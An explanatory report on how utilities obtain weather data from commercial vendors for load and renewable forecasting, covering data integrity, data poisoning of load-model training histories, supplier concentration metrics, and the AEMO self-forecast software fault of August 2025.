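# Commercial weather data and vendor datasets in utility forecasting models: supply chain, integrity and supplier concentration

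## How weather data reaches a utility's forecasting models

In the electricity industry, commercial weather data means the observations, forecasts and weather histories that utilities and grid operators buy from private companies and feed into their forecasting models. Most of this data starts out public. Government agencies run the stations and satellites, and a few large weather centres turn the measurements into global forecasts. Private vendors then blend and refine this public data and sell the result. The utility produces little of the weather data it depends on, so it has to worry about whether the values that arrive are correct and unaltered (integrity) and how many apparently separate suppliers depend on the same source (concentration).

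### What grid operators do with weather data

Utilities use weather data mainly to forecast load, the amount of electricity customers will draw in each hour of the coming days. Operators use the load forecast to schedule power plants. Temperature drives load through air conditioning and heating. *Guidance on Numerical Weather Prediction* (2024), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, lists weather forecasts as a key input to short-term forecasts of load and of wind and solar output. The choice of weather forecast can change these results because products differ in accuracy, resolution and update frequency.

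Wind and solar forecasts convert predicted wind, cloud and sunlight into megawatts. Rooftop solar also affects the load forecast, because a grid operator usually cannot meter it and sees its output only as lower demand. For example, Knowland (2023), in *Expanded Weather Analytics for 21-Day to Intra-Day Load Forecasting*, expected more than 6,500 MW of solar capacity by the end of that year in the six north-eastern US states where ISO New England runs the grid and the wholesale power market. The operator would be able to see only about 600 MW of it in real time. Snow that stays on the panels after a storm can put a load forecast off by thousands of megawatts, according to ISO New England's *ISO advances modeling of solar, wind energy output* (2023).

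Utilities also use weather data to set equipment limits. A transmission line can safely carry less current on a hot day, and Order No. 881, which the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued in December 2021, requires transmission providers to adjust line ratings to the forecast air temperature for service in the next ten days. If the temperature forecast is too low on a hot afternoon, utilities will therefore underestimate demand and overestimate how much current their lines can carry. In Australia, the market operator, AEMO, publishes a notice when forecast temperatures reach set thresholds so that generators review how much capacity they can offer in the heat (Akman, 2025, *Recent Developments in Incorporating Weather for Operational Forecasting at AEMO*).

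Some newer uses of weather data concern damage to power lines. Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, describes an ISO New England tool that estimates each transmission line's probability of failure from the weather forecast and alerts the control room when that probability is elevated. Larson (2026), in *Advanced Weather Forecasting*, surveys how utilities in fire-prone areas use very fine-scale weather models to decide when to cut power to a line before wind can bring it down on dry vegetation.

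### One temperature, from the airport to the vendor

In ISO New England's list of weather locations, "Hartford" is KBDL, the code for Bradley International Airport in Windsor Locks, north of the city. A forecast of tomorrow's 5 p.m. temperature for Hartford, Connecticut, is therefore a forecast for an instrument beside a runway at Bradley.

That instrument is part of the Automated Surface Observing System (ASOS), which the National Weather Service, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Department of Defense run together. The weather service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), says in *What's an Automated Surface Observing System (ASOS)?* that there are more than 900 such stations, mostly at airports, and that each reports every minute. A station's readings help forecast the next few hours. Longer-range forecasts depend on air that is still elsewhere,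 so weather centres need global data.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental centre whose forecasts much of the world uses. It receives around 800 million observations a day and makes around 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, which record radiation at many wavelengths. Scientists infer temperature and humidity from the pattern of radiation, and use ground stations and weather balloons to calibrate the instruments and detect their biases.

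The next step is data assimilation, which combines the new observations with a short earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *Assimilation methods* describes the result as a weighted average whose weights depend on the expected errors of each ingredient. For a single temperature the arithmetic fits on one line:

estimate = forecast + K × (reading − forecast), where K = F² / (F² + R²)

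Here F is the expected error of the short forecast and R the expected error of the reading. Suppose the short forecast gives 84°F for Bradley with an expected error of 2°F, and the station reports 87°F with an expected error of 1°F. Then K is 4/5 and the estimate is 86.4°F. If the centre instead assumed an error of 4°F for the station, K would fall to 1/5 and the estimate to 84.6°F. How far a wrong reading shifts the estimate therefore depends heavily on how accurate the centre believes its source to be. ECMWF uses four-dimensional variational assimilation, which makes such estimates for millions of values across space and time at once and keeps the result consistent with the laws of physics. Meteorologists call this result the analysis.

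A weather centre computes its forecast from the analysis. Numerical weather prediction (NWP) solves the equations of atmospheric physics on a grid, one short time step at a time. An AI weather model is instead a neural network trained on past data, usually a reanalysis. A reanalysis is a consistent reconstruction of past weather that a centre makes by running one assimilation system over decades of observations. ECMWF's ERA5 is the most widely used reanalysis.

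Both major Western centres now run AI models in daily operation. ECMWF introduced its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in 2025. NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model that, according to NOAA's *Change Log*, uses the design of Google DeepMind's GraphCast and was fine-tuned on data from both NOAA and ECMWF. Because of that overlap, the American and European forecasts are not fully independent sources. The AI models also still depend on the earlier links of the chain. AIFS starts from the same analysis as ECMWF's physical model, so an error in the observations or the assimilation reaches both.

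AIFS forecasts in six-hour steps on a grid of roughly 30 km, using each prediction as the input for the next. In summer, 5 p.m. in Hartford is 21:00 UTC, halfway between two steps, and the airport is unlikely to sit exactly on a grid point. Someone later in the supply chain has to interpolate between the time steps and adjust the forecast for the airport's location.

Vendors often blend the output of several weather models into a single forecast. DTN (2025), one of ISO New England's suppliers, says its software continually scores several global and regional models, blends them and then downscales the result to a precise location. A companion brochure from DTN (2025) also lists station observations, radar, satellite data and the company's own models as inputs. The Weather Company, another large vendor, advertises a blend of more than 100 models and collects readings from privately owned weather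 stations. Public agencies also blend models, and forecasters at the National Weather Service combine more than 30 model systems into a single forecast.

In its simplest form, a blend corrects each model for its recent bias at the site and gives more weight to the models that have lately done best there. DTN reports that its blend beats every model it contains. This is the vendor's own claim, but it is plausible because averaging cancels errors that the models do not share, though not those they have in common. Averaging also has a drawback on unusual days. Akman lists among AEMO's difficulties that providers minimise average error and so struggle to capture extremes and abrupt changes, which are the conditions in which an operator most needs the forecast.

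Blending also obscures where a number came from. A buyer who receives a forecast of 91°F for Hartford tomorrow cannot tell from that figure which models produced it or how they were weighted. To find out, the buyer would need a provenance record, which states where a data field originated, who processed it, when, and in which version. The vendor's name is a poor guide to the data's origin. Manajit Sengupta of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory told Utility Dive in 2019 that vendors typically adapted their solar forecasts from NOAA's.

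The utility's software requests data for a place and a range of hours through the vendor's application programming interface (API), which returns a table of values.

### ISO New England's weather inputs

ISO New England has published more about this last stage than most operators. In 2016 it subscribed to three private weather vendors and combined their daily forecasts into one, according to its article *One factor rises above the rest when accurately predicting future energy use* (2016). The same article describes a cold front that arrived unexpectedly that July and left peak demand 3,450 MW below forecast on one day, so operators had to tell power plants to cut output or shut down. The cause was an error in the weather forecast, not tampering.

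At that time the operator used weather data for eight cities. It moved to 23 on 27 July 2023, Knowland reports, and added wet bulb temperature (a measure of humid heat) and solar irradiance to the inputs. The new locations were meant to provide more local detail. One of them, Bedford, Massachusetts, is only 15 miles from Boston, but temperatures in the two can differ by as much as 30°F, according to ISO New England's *ISO-NE weather forecast improvements aid grid operations* (2023). The information originates at National Weather Service stations and reaches the operator through third-party vendors, according to the same article. Rojo (2024), in *Weather Applications in ISO New England's Long-Term Load Forecast*, lists a vendor as the source of the operator's ASOS observations, so measurements as well as forecasts come through vendors, including the public reading from Bradley.

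*Create Demand Forecast* (2023) sets out how ISO New England's forecasters use weather forecasts from Data Transmission Network (DTN), AccuWeather and Atmospheric G2. The procedure took effect in December 2023 and has a validity date of December 2025. Each morning the forecaster retrieves all three forecasts and checks whether they agree. If they diverge, the forecaster compares them with the National Weather Service and with forecasts on the internet or in the media. A daily report shows each vendor's accuracy over the past seven days. The forecaster then confirms that the load models are using the best available weather forecast, and publishes a first demand forecast by 5:30 a.m. and a second by 9:30. A colleague on another shift or a designated analyst reviews the work daily.

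It is less clear whether the forecaster still averages the three feeds or picks one. Knowland spoke of "blended weather" in August 2023, but the procedure's revision history shows that ISO New England deleted a step for changing the weather weighting factors in 2019, and the current steps have the forecaster verify that the "desired weather service" is selected. This matters for security because averaging three equally weighted feeds reduces an error in one of them to a third of its size, whereas the full error reaches the model if the forecaster uses only that feed.

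The Hartford temperature now enters several load models. Some are neural networks, which ISO New England has used for more than 20 years, according to Zheng. Another program searches the archive for up to five past days with similar weather, and the forecaster adjusts the demand on those days for growth and the remaining weather differences. The forecaster weights the outputs of all the models, favoring those that have performed well. If actual demand differs from the forecast by more than 400 MW and the gap looks likely to persist, the forecaster issues a new forecast later in the day.

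*Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast* (Roberts, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in March 2026, with load forecasting at the same number of cities. It also describes a prototype that downloads NOAA's global ensemble, a set of 31 alternative forecasts, directly from the public source and uses the grid point nearest each city. This bypasses the vendor but loses its local corrections. The grid points are 12 to 17 miles apart. The data comes every three hours, so ISO New England has to estimate values for the hours in between and may miss the day's true maximum.

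### Three kinds of weather history

The 5 p.m. temperature in Hartford can later be stored in three forms. The observation is what the instrument at Bradley recorded, say 88°F. The archived forecast is what the vendor issued the day before, say 91°F, stored as issued. The reanalysis value is what a later reconstruction such as ERA5 gives for the nearest grid point, perhaps 86°F, and it represents an area many miles across. These values can differ without any of them being an error, and a database column headed "temperature" may hold any of the three.

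Observation data can also include estimates. DTN sells up to 30 years of past station data that it describes as "gap-filled", meaning that some values fill in for readings that nobody took.

ISO New England uses all three. Its day-ahead forecasts use vendor forecasts for the 23 stations. It trains its long-range models, which look decades ahead, on nine to ten years of ERA5 data from the grid points nearest those stations. Rojo describes how the operator also tests these models on ERA5, then runs them on a climate-adjusted version from the same points. This is careful practice, because a model trained on one kind of weather history and run on another will make errors even when every input value is correct.

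Part of the error is a simple offset. If the reanalysis runs two degrees cooler than the airport on summer afternoons, a load model trained on the reanalysis associates a given demand with a temperature two degrees below the airport reading. It will then predict too much demand on every such afternoon if it is run with airport temperatures.

A second part comes from the uncertainty of forecasts, and correcting the offset does not remove it. Suppose demand rises by b megawatts for each degree of observed temperature, and that the forecast equals the true temperature plus a random error unrelated to it. The best response to a one-degree rise in the forecast is then smaller than b:

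best response = b × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the temperature from day to day and E the variance of the forecast error. With a day-to-day spread of 8°F and a typical forecast error of 4°F, the factor is 64/80, or 0.8. A model fitted to observations uses the full b and overreacts to the forecast by a quarter. One fitted to archived forecasts learns the right response automatically, provided the archive holds forecasts made equally far ahead, since errors grow with the horizon.

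Real forecasts do not follow that assumption exactly. Vendors may already have pulled their values towards normal, which reduces or removes the overreaction. Roberts notes that forecasts tend to be too low for very hot periods and too high for severe cold, so a load model trained on observed temperatures will tend to underpredict load on the hottest days. How a load model should respond to forecast temperatures therefore depends on how the supplier makes its forecasts, and changing vendors can make the model less accurate even if the new vendor's forecasts are better.

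ECMWF recently measured an upset of this kind in its own system, caused by an upgrade rather than a faulty sensor or an intruder. In 2026 it improved its physical model and assimilation, with stronger coupling between ocean and atmosphere and better treatment of sea ice. The first version of AIFS had been trained on older analyses. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF started this version from the new analyses, its errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20%.

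*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining the model with five months of trial data from the upgraded system. Training on that data alone in a final step either overfitted or failed to teach the model the new behaviour, depending on the learning rate. Mixing it with the older operational data worked better. Forecasts of Arctic temperatures near the ground were still up to 30% worse when scored against the analysis, though the losses looked smaller against observations. These figures describe a weather model and should not be applied to a load model. ECMWF knew of the change in advance and had trial data to train on, but a utility whose vendor replaces one component of a blend without notice has neither the warning nor the data.

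### Altered feeds and poisoned histories

An attacker can alter the data that a trained forecasting model receives when it makes a forecast, which is called live input manipulation. This does not damage the model, so correct forecasts return as soon as the data is correct again. An attacker can also corrupt the data that analysts use to train the model, which is called data poisoning. The trained model then makes errors even when its inputs are correct.

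An attacker who tampers with a utility's live weather feed can also corrupt its training history (the stored past inputs and outcomes from which analysts fit a model) without further work, because the feed is later added to that history. *Operations Forecast Analyst*, an undated ISO New England job notice, lists monitoring the accuracy of the load models and retraining them to correct deficiencies. Some of the operator's neural networks pick up recent data without an analyst deciding to retrain them. The procedure describes these as "fast" learners, which give more weight to the past two days of weather and demand.

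If someone lowers the temperatures in a feed by five degrees on hot afternoons, the load forecast will be too low while the change lasts. The demand meters are unaffected, so the archive records the actual high demand alongside falsely mild temperatures. A model retrained on enough of these pairs will associate mild afternoons with high demand, and will forecast too much demand once the feed is correct again. This change from low forecasts to high ones could easily mislead an engineer who is looking for a continuation of the original fault. If only one hot afternoon in ten carried the false value, the lasting error would be roughly a tenth as large and harder to notice.

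The effect of an attack on later versions of the load model depends on which weather data the utility stores for training. If the attacker altered a forecast and the model trains on observations, the next retraining is clean. If the model trains on archived forecasts, or if the attacker altered the observations themselves, the false values enter the training data. A broken sensor or software fault that shifts the same temperatures leaves an identical archive, so the utility cannot distinguish poisoning from an accident using the stored values alone.

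False weather observations can do some damage even if no model is retrained on them. ISO New England's forecasters judge their vendors by accuracy over the past seven days, which means comparing old forecasts with observations. A false reading at an airport would make an accurate vendor look wrong, and would make a vendor whose forecast missed in the same direction look more accurate than it was. A forecaster who followed the procedure correctly could then switch to the worse feed.

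## Tracing each input to its source and measuring supplier concentration

A utility that buys forecasts from three weather vendors may still depend on a single weather centre, station network or piece of software. Its contracts and invoices name only the vendors, so an analyst has to trace each weather value back towards the instruments and global forecasts it came from, and then estimate how much of the utility's forecast depends on each source.

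### An inventory of weather inputs

The analyst starts with an inventory that has one entry for each weather field a model uses. A field here is one variable for one place from one supplier, such as a vendor's hourly temperature forecast for Hartford. An entry for that feed might look like this:

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and use | Day-ahead load model; live input and training history | A fault in the feed may also reach the next trained version |
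| Kind of data | Forecast, stored as issued | Observations and reanalysis values are not interchangeable with it |
| Vendor and product | DTN, hourly point forecast | Identifies whom to call when a value looks wrong |
| Vendor's owner | Legal name of the parent company, with the date of the check | Two vendors may have one owner |
| Vendor's sources | Weather centres and models, with approximate shares | Exposes shared upstream sources |
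| Versions | Vendor's product version and upstream model version | A change in either can shift the values |
| Station | KBDL, Bradley International Airport | Fixes the location and allows a check against the public reading |
| Station operator | The federal agencies behind ASOS | Identifies who maintains the instrument |
| Evidence | Contract, vendor's written answer, inference or unknown | Tells later readers how far to trust the entry |

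The station identifier matters because a vendor can change weather stations without changing the place name. Hartford has a second airport, Brainard (KHFD), inside the city. If a vendor switched its "Hartford" forecast from Bradley to Brainard, the utility would still receive plausible numbers under the same label, but its load forecasts would get slightly worse without an obvious cause.

Version numbers help to explain sudden changes. ECMWF's 2026 upgrade made the first version of AIFS less accurate. A utility that had recorded its vendor's reliance on that version could have checked the upgrade as a likely cause before suspecting tampering. The entry for an AI weather model should also name its training data, since many of these models were trained on ERA5.

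The evidence row is easy to leave out, but without it, an empty box under "vendor's sources" could mean either that the vendor refused to answer or that nobody asked.

The inventory grows quickly. ISO New England uses 23 weather locations and three vendors, so temperature, wet bulb temperature and solar irradiance alone would make 207 fields. But most fields share a vendor product with others, so the analyst can describe each product once and link the stations to it. Getting the answers about each product takes longer than recording them.

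Even a national operator may not have all of this written down. *Operational Forecasting in the WEM Review* (2025), by Western Australia's state energy policy body, Energy Policy WA, examines how AEMO forecasts for the state's electricity market. It proposes that AEMO document its forecasting process and write a technical specification for the model, citing reproducibility and the loss of institutional knowledge among its reasons. It also proposes a review of how AEMO manages changes and separates its development system from the live one. AEMO's own *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) recommends something close to an inventory of the power sector's technology suppliers, with "vendor mapping", audits and an assessment of any remaining dependence. That passage is about device makers, software vendors and cloud services, but a weather feed that arrives through an API carries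 much the same risk.

### What vendors disclose and what they withhold

Vendors are fairly open about the kinds of data they use, but a buyer cannot tell from the brochures and advertisements of DTN and The Weather Company how much of a given forecast comes from ECMWF and how much from NOAA.

A count of models can also overstate how many sources a vendor uses. A vendor that counted each forecast in NOAA's global ensemble separately could advertise 31 models that all come from one source.

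Vendors have a commercial reason not to disclose each model's share of the blend, because the blend is a large part of what they sell. The shares may also change from day to day and between summer and winter, because DTN says its software scores the models continually. A buyer is more likely to get a useful answer by asking for each share's range over the past year than by asking for a single figure.

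Grid operators withhold information too. AEMO measures and publishes the accuracy of its weather suppliers but identifies the suppliers only by letter. AEMO's *Temperature Forecast Analysis for Winter 2022* (2023) covers three contracted providers, one newly chosen after a procurement that compared several vendors. Its *Temperature Forecast Analysis for Winter 2023* (2024) also covers three. Each provider can see from the reports how it compares with its competitors, but an electricity retailer in Sydney cannot tell from them whether it shares a supplier with AEMO. If it does, the retailer and AEMO will tend to misforecast demand on the same days and in the same direction.

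When a vendor will not give its shares, an analyst can estimate them by comparing its forecasts with those of the public centres:

vendor forecast = a + w₁ × ECMWF forecast + w₂ × NOAA forecast + remainder

Here a is a constant local correction, and w₁ and w₂ are the implied weights. Suppose ECMWF forecasts 92°F for one afternoon, NOAA 88°F and the vendor 91°F. If the vendor used only those two models and made no local correction, the weights would be 0.75 for ECMWF and 0.25 for NOAA. One afternoon is weak evidence, so the analyst would fit the equation to several months of forecasts with the same lead time.

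The estimate is rougher than it looks because it depends on the few days when the two centres' forecasts differ. On most days they roughly agree, and those days contain almost no information about the split. The equation would also credit ECMWF with the influence of any other model that behaves like ECMWF's. That second fault is tolerable here because the buyer wants to know how closely the vendor's forecast will follow ECMWF's when that forecast is wrong.

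The timing of a vendor's updates can also help identify its sources. Weather centres run their global models at fixed hours. If a vendor's forecast regularly jumps soon after one centre publishes a new run, and goes stale when that run is late, the vendor probably depends heavily on that centre.

### The vendor market

ISO New England's *List of Weather-BTMPV-Wind Forecast Vendors* names 17 suppliers. (BTMPV stands for behind-the-meter photovoltaics, such as rooftop solar.) The list is undated, and inclusion does not mean that ISO New England buys from the company.

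Ten entries have addresses in the United States. They include the operator's three weather services (DTN, AccuWeather and Atmospheric G2), along with Maxar, CustomWeather, Precision Weather Service and Energy Forecasting Solutions. The other seven are in Europe: Energy & Meteo Systems, WeProg and the national weather service DWD in Germany, Enfor and ConWx in Denmark, StormGeo in Norway and Meteologica in Spain. The list appears to offer plenty of choice to a buyer who wants a second or third forecast.

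The list is less helpful on ownership. Its compiler wrote "StormGeo (DNV Sub?)", evidently unsure whether StormGeo was a subsidiary of DNV, a Norwegian certification and engineering company that the list includes separately. DNV held a minority stake until 2021, when the Swedish engineering group Alfa Laval bought StormGeo. The contact for Atmospheric G2 has an ibm.com email address. IBM owned The Weather Company from 2016 until early 2024, when it sold the business to the private equity firm Francisco Partners. At the time of the list, a utility that bought from both Atmospheric G2 and The Weather Company would have had good reason to ask whether the two forecasts came from one system.

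Other entries show earlier takeovers in their names, such as "UL / AWS Truepower", "PRT/Enverus" and "Maxar (MDA)". Vaisala, a Finnish maker of weather instruments, then bought Maxar's forecasting business in late 2024, so the inventory needs a date beside each owner's name.

DWD differs from the other 16 because it is a public weather centre that runs its own global model, and private vendors can build on its output. A buyer with one feed from DWD and another from a company that relies heavily on DWD's model would have little more than one independent source, despite holding two contracts.

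ISO New England gives no upstream source for any of the 17 entries, so readers cannot tell from the list how many share one. The overlap is probably large, because few organisations gather enough data to start a global forecast of their own. A vendor can run its own regional model for New England, but regional models normally take the conditions at their edges from a global forecast, usually a public one. Most of the 16 companies probably depend on ECMWF, NOAA and a few other national centres, in proportions that only the companies know. Sengupta's 2019 remark about solar vendors and NOAA is consistent with this.

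### The effective number of suppliers

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl index to measure how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared market shares, and it works equally well for the weights in a blend of forecasts. Suppose a utility gives its three vendors weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

H = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers, here 2.6. Three equally weighted vendors would give 3, and a single vendor would give 1.

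Now suppose that the vendors take 80, 60 and 50 percent of their forecasts from weather centre A and the rest from centre B. The utility can multiply each vendor's weight by those shares and add up the results for each centre:

| Vendor | Weight in the blend | From centre A | From centre B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
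| Total | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The upstream index is 0.68² + 0.32², or 0.565, which corresponds to 1.8 effective suppliers, even though the utility pays three companies.

The total for centre A can be used by itself to estimate how an error there would affect the blended forecast. If centre A's temperature forecast is 5°F too low and all three vendors pass the error on, the blended forecast will be 3.4°F too low. The same error at the largest vendor would lower it by only 2.5°F. The most important supplier in this example is therefore centre A, with which the utility has no contract.

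The same calculation works for owners. If the first and third vendors merged, the owners' shares would be 0.7 and 0.3, and the effective number would fall from 2.6 to 1.7. Whether that matters depends on the kind of failure. A bankruptcy or a stolen administrator's password could affect both of the merged company's feeds at once, but an ordinary forecasting error might not if the company kept its two forecasting systems separate.

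These results depend on accurate shares. Suppose the largest vendor in the example refuses to disclose its sources. The utility has 1.5 effective upstream suppliers if that vendor takes everything from centre A, and 2.7 if it runs a wholly independent model. That range is too wide to be very useful, so it seems prudent to plan on the lower figure until the vendor shows otherwise.

The weights must also be the ones currently in use. If ISO New England's forecasters now pick one of their three feeds instead of averaging them, the weights are 1, 0 and 0, and the operator has one effective supplier with two in reserve.

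### Measuring shared errors

A utility that cannot get the shares can still measure how similarly its vendors fail, because it needs only their archived forecasts and the observed temperatures. Suppose there are N forecasts with the same typical error σ, and each pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the error in their plain average is then:

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be σ²/N. Comparing the two expressions gives the number of independent forecasts that would do as well as the actual ones:

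effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Three forecasts with an error correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent ones. If each vendor's typical error is 4°F, the average of the three has a typical error of 3.7°F, compared with 2.3°F if the vendors were independent. Adding more forecasts of the same kind hardly helps, because ten are equivalent to only 1.22 independent ones, and the effective number can never exceed 1.25, the reciprocal of the correlation.

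The figure of 0.8 is illustrative, and each utility has to measure its own by correlating the forecasts' errors rather than the forecasts themselves. All competent forecasts rise in July and fall in January, so they would correlate almost perfectly even if their errors were unrelated.

A correlation coefficient ignores any constant offset. If every vendor is 3°F too warm on very cold nights, an analyst who examines only those nights could find a low correlation between the vendors' errors and conclude that the vendors are independent. Analysts therefore also need to check the average bias in each kind of weather.

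AEMO's providers have shown this kind of common bias. RenewEconomy's *Dud weather forecasts prove a headache for AEMO* quotes the operator's finding for western Adelaide: "The systematic over-forecasting bias is evident for all providers in extreme cold temperatures". When forecasts are too warm during cold weather, operators underestimate heating demand. Averaging the three providers' forecasts would not have removed the bias. Years earlier, AEMO's *Temperature Forecast Analysis for Summer 2018-19* (2019) found that every provider forecast poorly for Melbourne Airport and that each provider's best forecasts were for Archerfield, in Brisbane.

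Findings like these do not prove that the providers share a source. Some places are hard to forecast, and three independent models could all miss the same pool of cold air if their grids were too coarse to resolve it. Either way, buying from several providers would give little protection that night, but the cause affects the remedy. A vendor with different upstream sources would help if the providers share a source, while a better local model or an extra station would help if the location is hard to forecast.

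When forecasters all make the same error, the consequences can be considerable. In early July 2022, extreme cold in Queensland surprised both the forecasters and AEMO, according to RenewEconomy. Demand reached 8,716 MW, a winter record for the state. AEMO declared a shortage of reserves on 4 and 5 July, and on 5 July it called on emergency reserves and paid customers to use less. Cloud and demand were also hard to predict on those days, so temperature was only part of the problem, and nobody has suggested interference.

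AEMO had replaced an underperforming provider that year. The new one, Provider B, was the most accurate of the three at 4, 24 and 72 hours ahead, but the least accurate at one hour. AEMO therefore planned to review the weights in its demand forecasting system and give Provider B more influence. That is a reasonable response to the scores, but it increases dependence on one supplier. If a blend moved from three equal weights to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the effective number of suppliers would fall from 3 to 2.7, and a fault at the favoured provider would do 50% more damage. The utility has to weigh that risk against the everyday gain in accuracy.

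Neither measure would reveal a shared dependency that has not yet failed. Wind and solar plants hundreds of miles apart may have forecast errors that look nearly independent for years, even though the same company's software produces all the forecasts.

### One software update and 34 power plants

This happened in Australia on 19 August 2025. The forecasts were of electricity output, one step further down the chain than weather, but the dependence on a supplier was the same kind.

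The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the National Electricity Market, which covers the country's eastern and southern states. Every five minutes, its software sets an output target for each generator. A wind or solar plant's target cannot exceed an estimate of how much the plant could produce with the wind or sunshine available. The plant's owner may send AEMO its own estimate, called a self-forecast, which can come from a specialist company. Otherwise, AEMO uses estimates from its own wind and solar forecasting systems.

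A software update by one self-forecast provider wrongly set the available output of 34 wind and solar plants to zero from 11:45 to 12:15, according to an AEMO notice quoted in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (McArdle, 2025). As a result, AEMO's software gave the plants targets of zero and scheduled other generators in their place.

The sun was still shining, and many of the plants went on generating almost as before. The market's rules normally let these plants produce whatever the weather allows, and the target limits them only when AEMO's software applies a cap. McArdle notes that no cap was in force. The grid therefore received both the solar power that AEMO's software had treated as lost and the power meant to replace it.

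WattClarity's *High level view of some contributing factors to 19 August frequency spike* (2025) uses market data to reconstruct what followed. Within ten minutes, the solar output that AEMO's software counted as available on the mainland fell from 5,167 MW to 3,406 MW, while wind fell only from 2,368 MW to 2,266 MW. The combined drop was roughly a quarter of the wind and solar power then available, and one company's update accounted for nearly all of it.

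Too much generation raises a power grid's frequency. Australia's grid runs at 50 hertz, and in normal operation AEMO keeps it below 50.15. The frequency passed that limit at 11:52, peaked at 50.21 hertz at 12:06, and was back within the limit by 12:11.

The problem ended when the provider noticed the error and suppressed the self-forecasts for the affected plants, after which AEMO's systems switched automatically to AEMO's own estimates, according to the official account in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025). AEMO also bought more of the reserve that lowers frequency, raising the requirement from the usual 210 MW to 400 MW. WattClarity dates that increase to 12:10, almost the moment when the correct forecasts returned, so the two effects are hard to separate. The corrected forecasts probably accounted for most of the recovery,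 because they removed an error of well over 1,000 MW, while the extra reserve came to 190 MW.

AEMO's figures for the event differ slightly. Its scheduling notice gives a surplus of about 1,550 MW, while its frequency report gives a total error of about 1,700 MW "at one point", presumably the maximum. AEMO's 2026 risk review gives about 15 minutes for the time the frequency was outside the normal band, but the frequency report gives 1,139.2 seconds, or 19 minutes. The longer figure is more likely to be right, because the measurements that WattClarity published show a little over 18 minutes.

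The excursion was small, but while the surplus lasted, it drew on reserves that AEMO keeps for sudden faults, leaving the grid less protected against them. AEMO warns that a second failure during such an error could develop into a severe incident, and that a large uncorrected error could keep pushing the frequency until the system failed. Smaller disturbances occur without any software fault. AEMO reports that combined forecasting errors at several wind and solar plants, and problems controlling some of them, often push the frequency close to the edge of its normal band and sometimes past it.

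This was an accident that affected only live data, and the correct forecasts ended it within minutes. The false values could still end up in training data. Half an hour of five-minute values for 34 plants comes to about 200 false zeros, which anyone training a model on archived self-forecasts from that day should remove.

Each week, AEMO compares a plant's self-forecasts with its own forecasts and stops using the plant's if they are worse on average, as WattClarity's *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance* explains. A provider can pass this test every week until its software fails. While designing the scheme, AEMO also planned automatic checks on incoming values. *Market Participant Self-Forecasting Technologies Workshop*, a summary from the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA), lists a range check and a check on the recent average error, and records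 that AEMO had decided against a check for frozen values. The checks in use in 2025 may have been different. A range check would not have helped in any case, because zero is a normal output for a solar plant at night. A check that accounted for the time of day, or detected 34 plants dropping to zero together, would have had a better chance of catching the error.

Afterwards AEMO kept the affected plants on its own forecasts until it was satisfied that the risk had passed, and the provider changed how it releases software. In November 2025 AEMO declared a scheduling error, which may entitle some generators to compensation. No frequency standard exists for such events, so AEMO has proposed that the panel that sets reliability standards consider one. AEMO later published a separate incident report, announced in WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast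 Vendor glitch*. AEMO plans to examine the risk in its 2027 review.

An inventory with one more column, for the company that supplies each plant's forecast, could have exposed this dependency beforehand. Adding up the megawatts for each company shows how much generation a single faulty update could misstate. AEMO already keeps a similar register for equipment manufacturers to track known problems with their models. It does this because a few manufacturers supply most of the new wind, solar and battery plants, and one fault could affect them all. It could do the same for forecast providers.

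Energy Policy WA has proposed that the operator, AEMO, do all the forecasting in Western Australia, because plant owners there have little incentive to forecast accurately. This would remove the dependence on outside providers, but it would also put every wind and solar plant in that market on one forecasting system. On 19 August the eastern market recovered quickly because AEMO had a second set of forecasts, made separately from the provider's, ready to use. If AEMO becomes the only forecaster in Western Australia, it will need a backup source for when its own system fails.

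## Estimating what a corrupted weather input would do to a forecast

An inventory shows which suppliers a load forecast depends on. To decide which to check first, a utility also needs to know how many megawatts a false value from each one would change the forecast by. Ordinary errors in weather data give a first estimate, because they put wrong temperatures into load models every day.

### How much load forecast error comes from weather

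An analyst can measure how much of a load forecast's error came from the weather forecast by running the load model twice for the same past day, first with the weather forecast issued at the time and then with the weather that occurred (a backcast). If the backcast has a much smaller error, the weather forecast caused most of the original error.

Ait-Laoussine and Palazzi (2021), in *Better forecasting leads to lower costs, greater reliability*, report that East Bay Community Energy's forecast error for 15 August 2020 fell by nearly 70% in a backcast, which reran the model with the actual weather. East Bay supplies electricity to more than 550,000 homes and businesses near San Francisco. Its original error at the peak was around 5%, compared with less than 3% on a typical day. Extreme heat had raised demand across California on 14 and 15 August, and the state's electricity suppliers had scheduled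 over 2,000 MW, or about 4.5%, too little for each day's peak. The grid operator, CAISO, ran short of reserves and ordered rotating outages.

The two authors worked for East Bay and for Myst AI, the company that made its load forecasts, so they had some reason to blame the weather data rather than the load model. The result is still plausible, because CAISO described the weather as a once-in-30-years event. But they examined that day because the forecast had failed, so 70% is not a typical share. The result also does not show how much of the statewide shortfall came from weather forecasts. East Bay responded by adding forecasts from several weather providers.

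Texas had a related problem, also accidental, during the winter storm of December 2022. The main load models of ERCOT, the state's grid operator, were not working, and the backup system's models could use only one weather provider. An ERCOT forecaster quoted by S&P Global said this led to higher errors than the main models would have made. General Electric, which supplied the backup system, defended its software and said it was helping ERCOT configure it.

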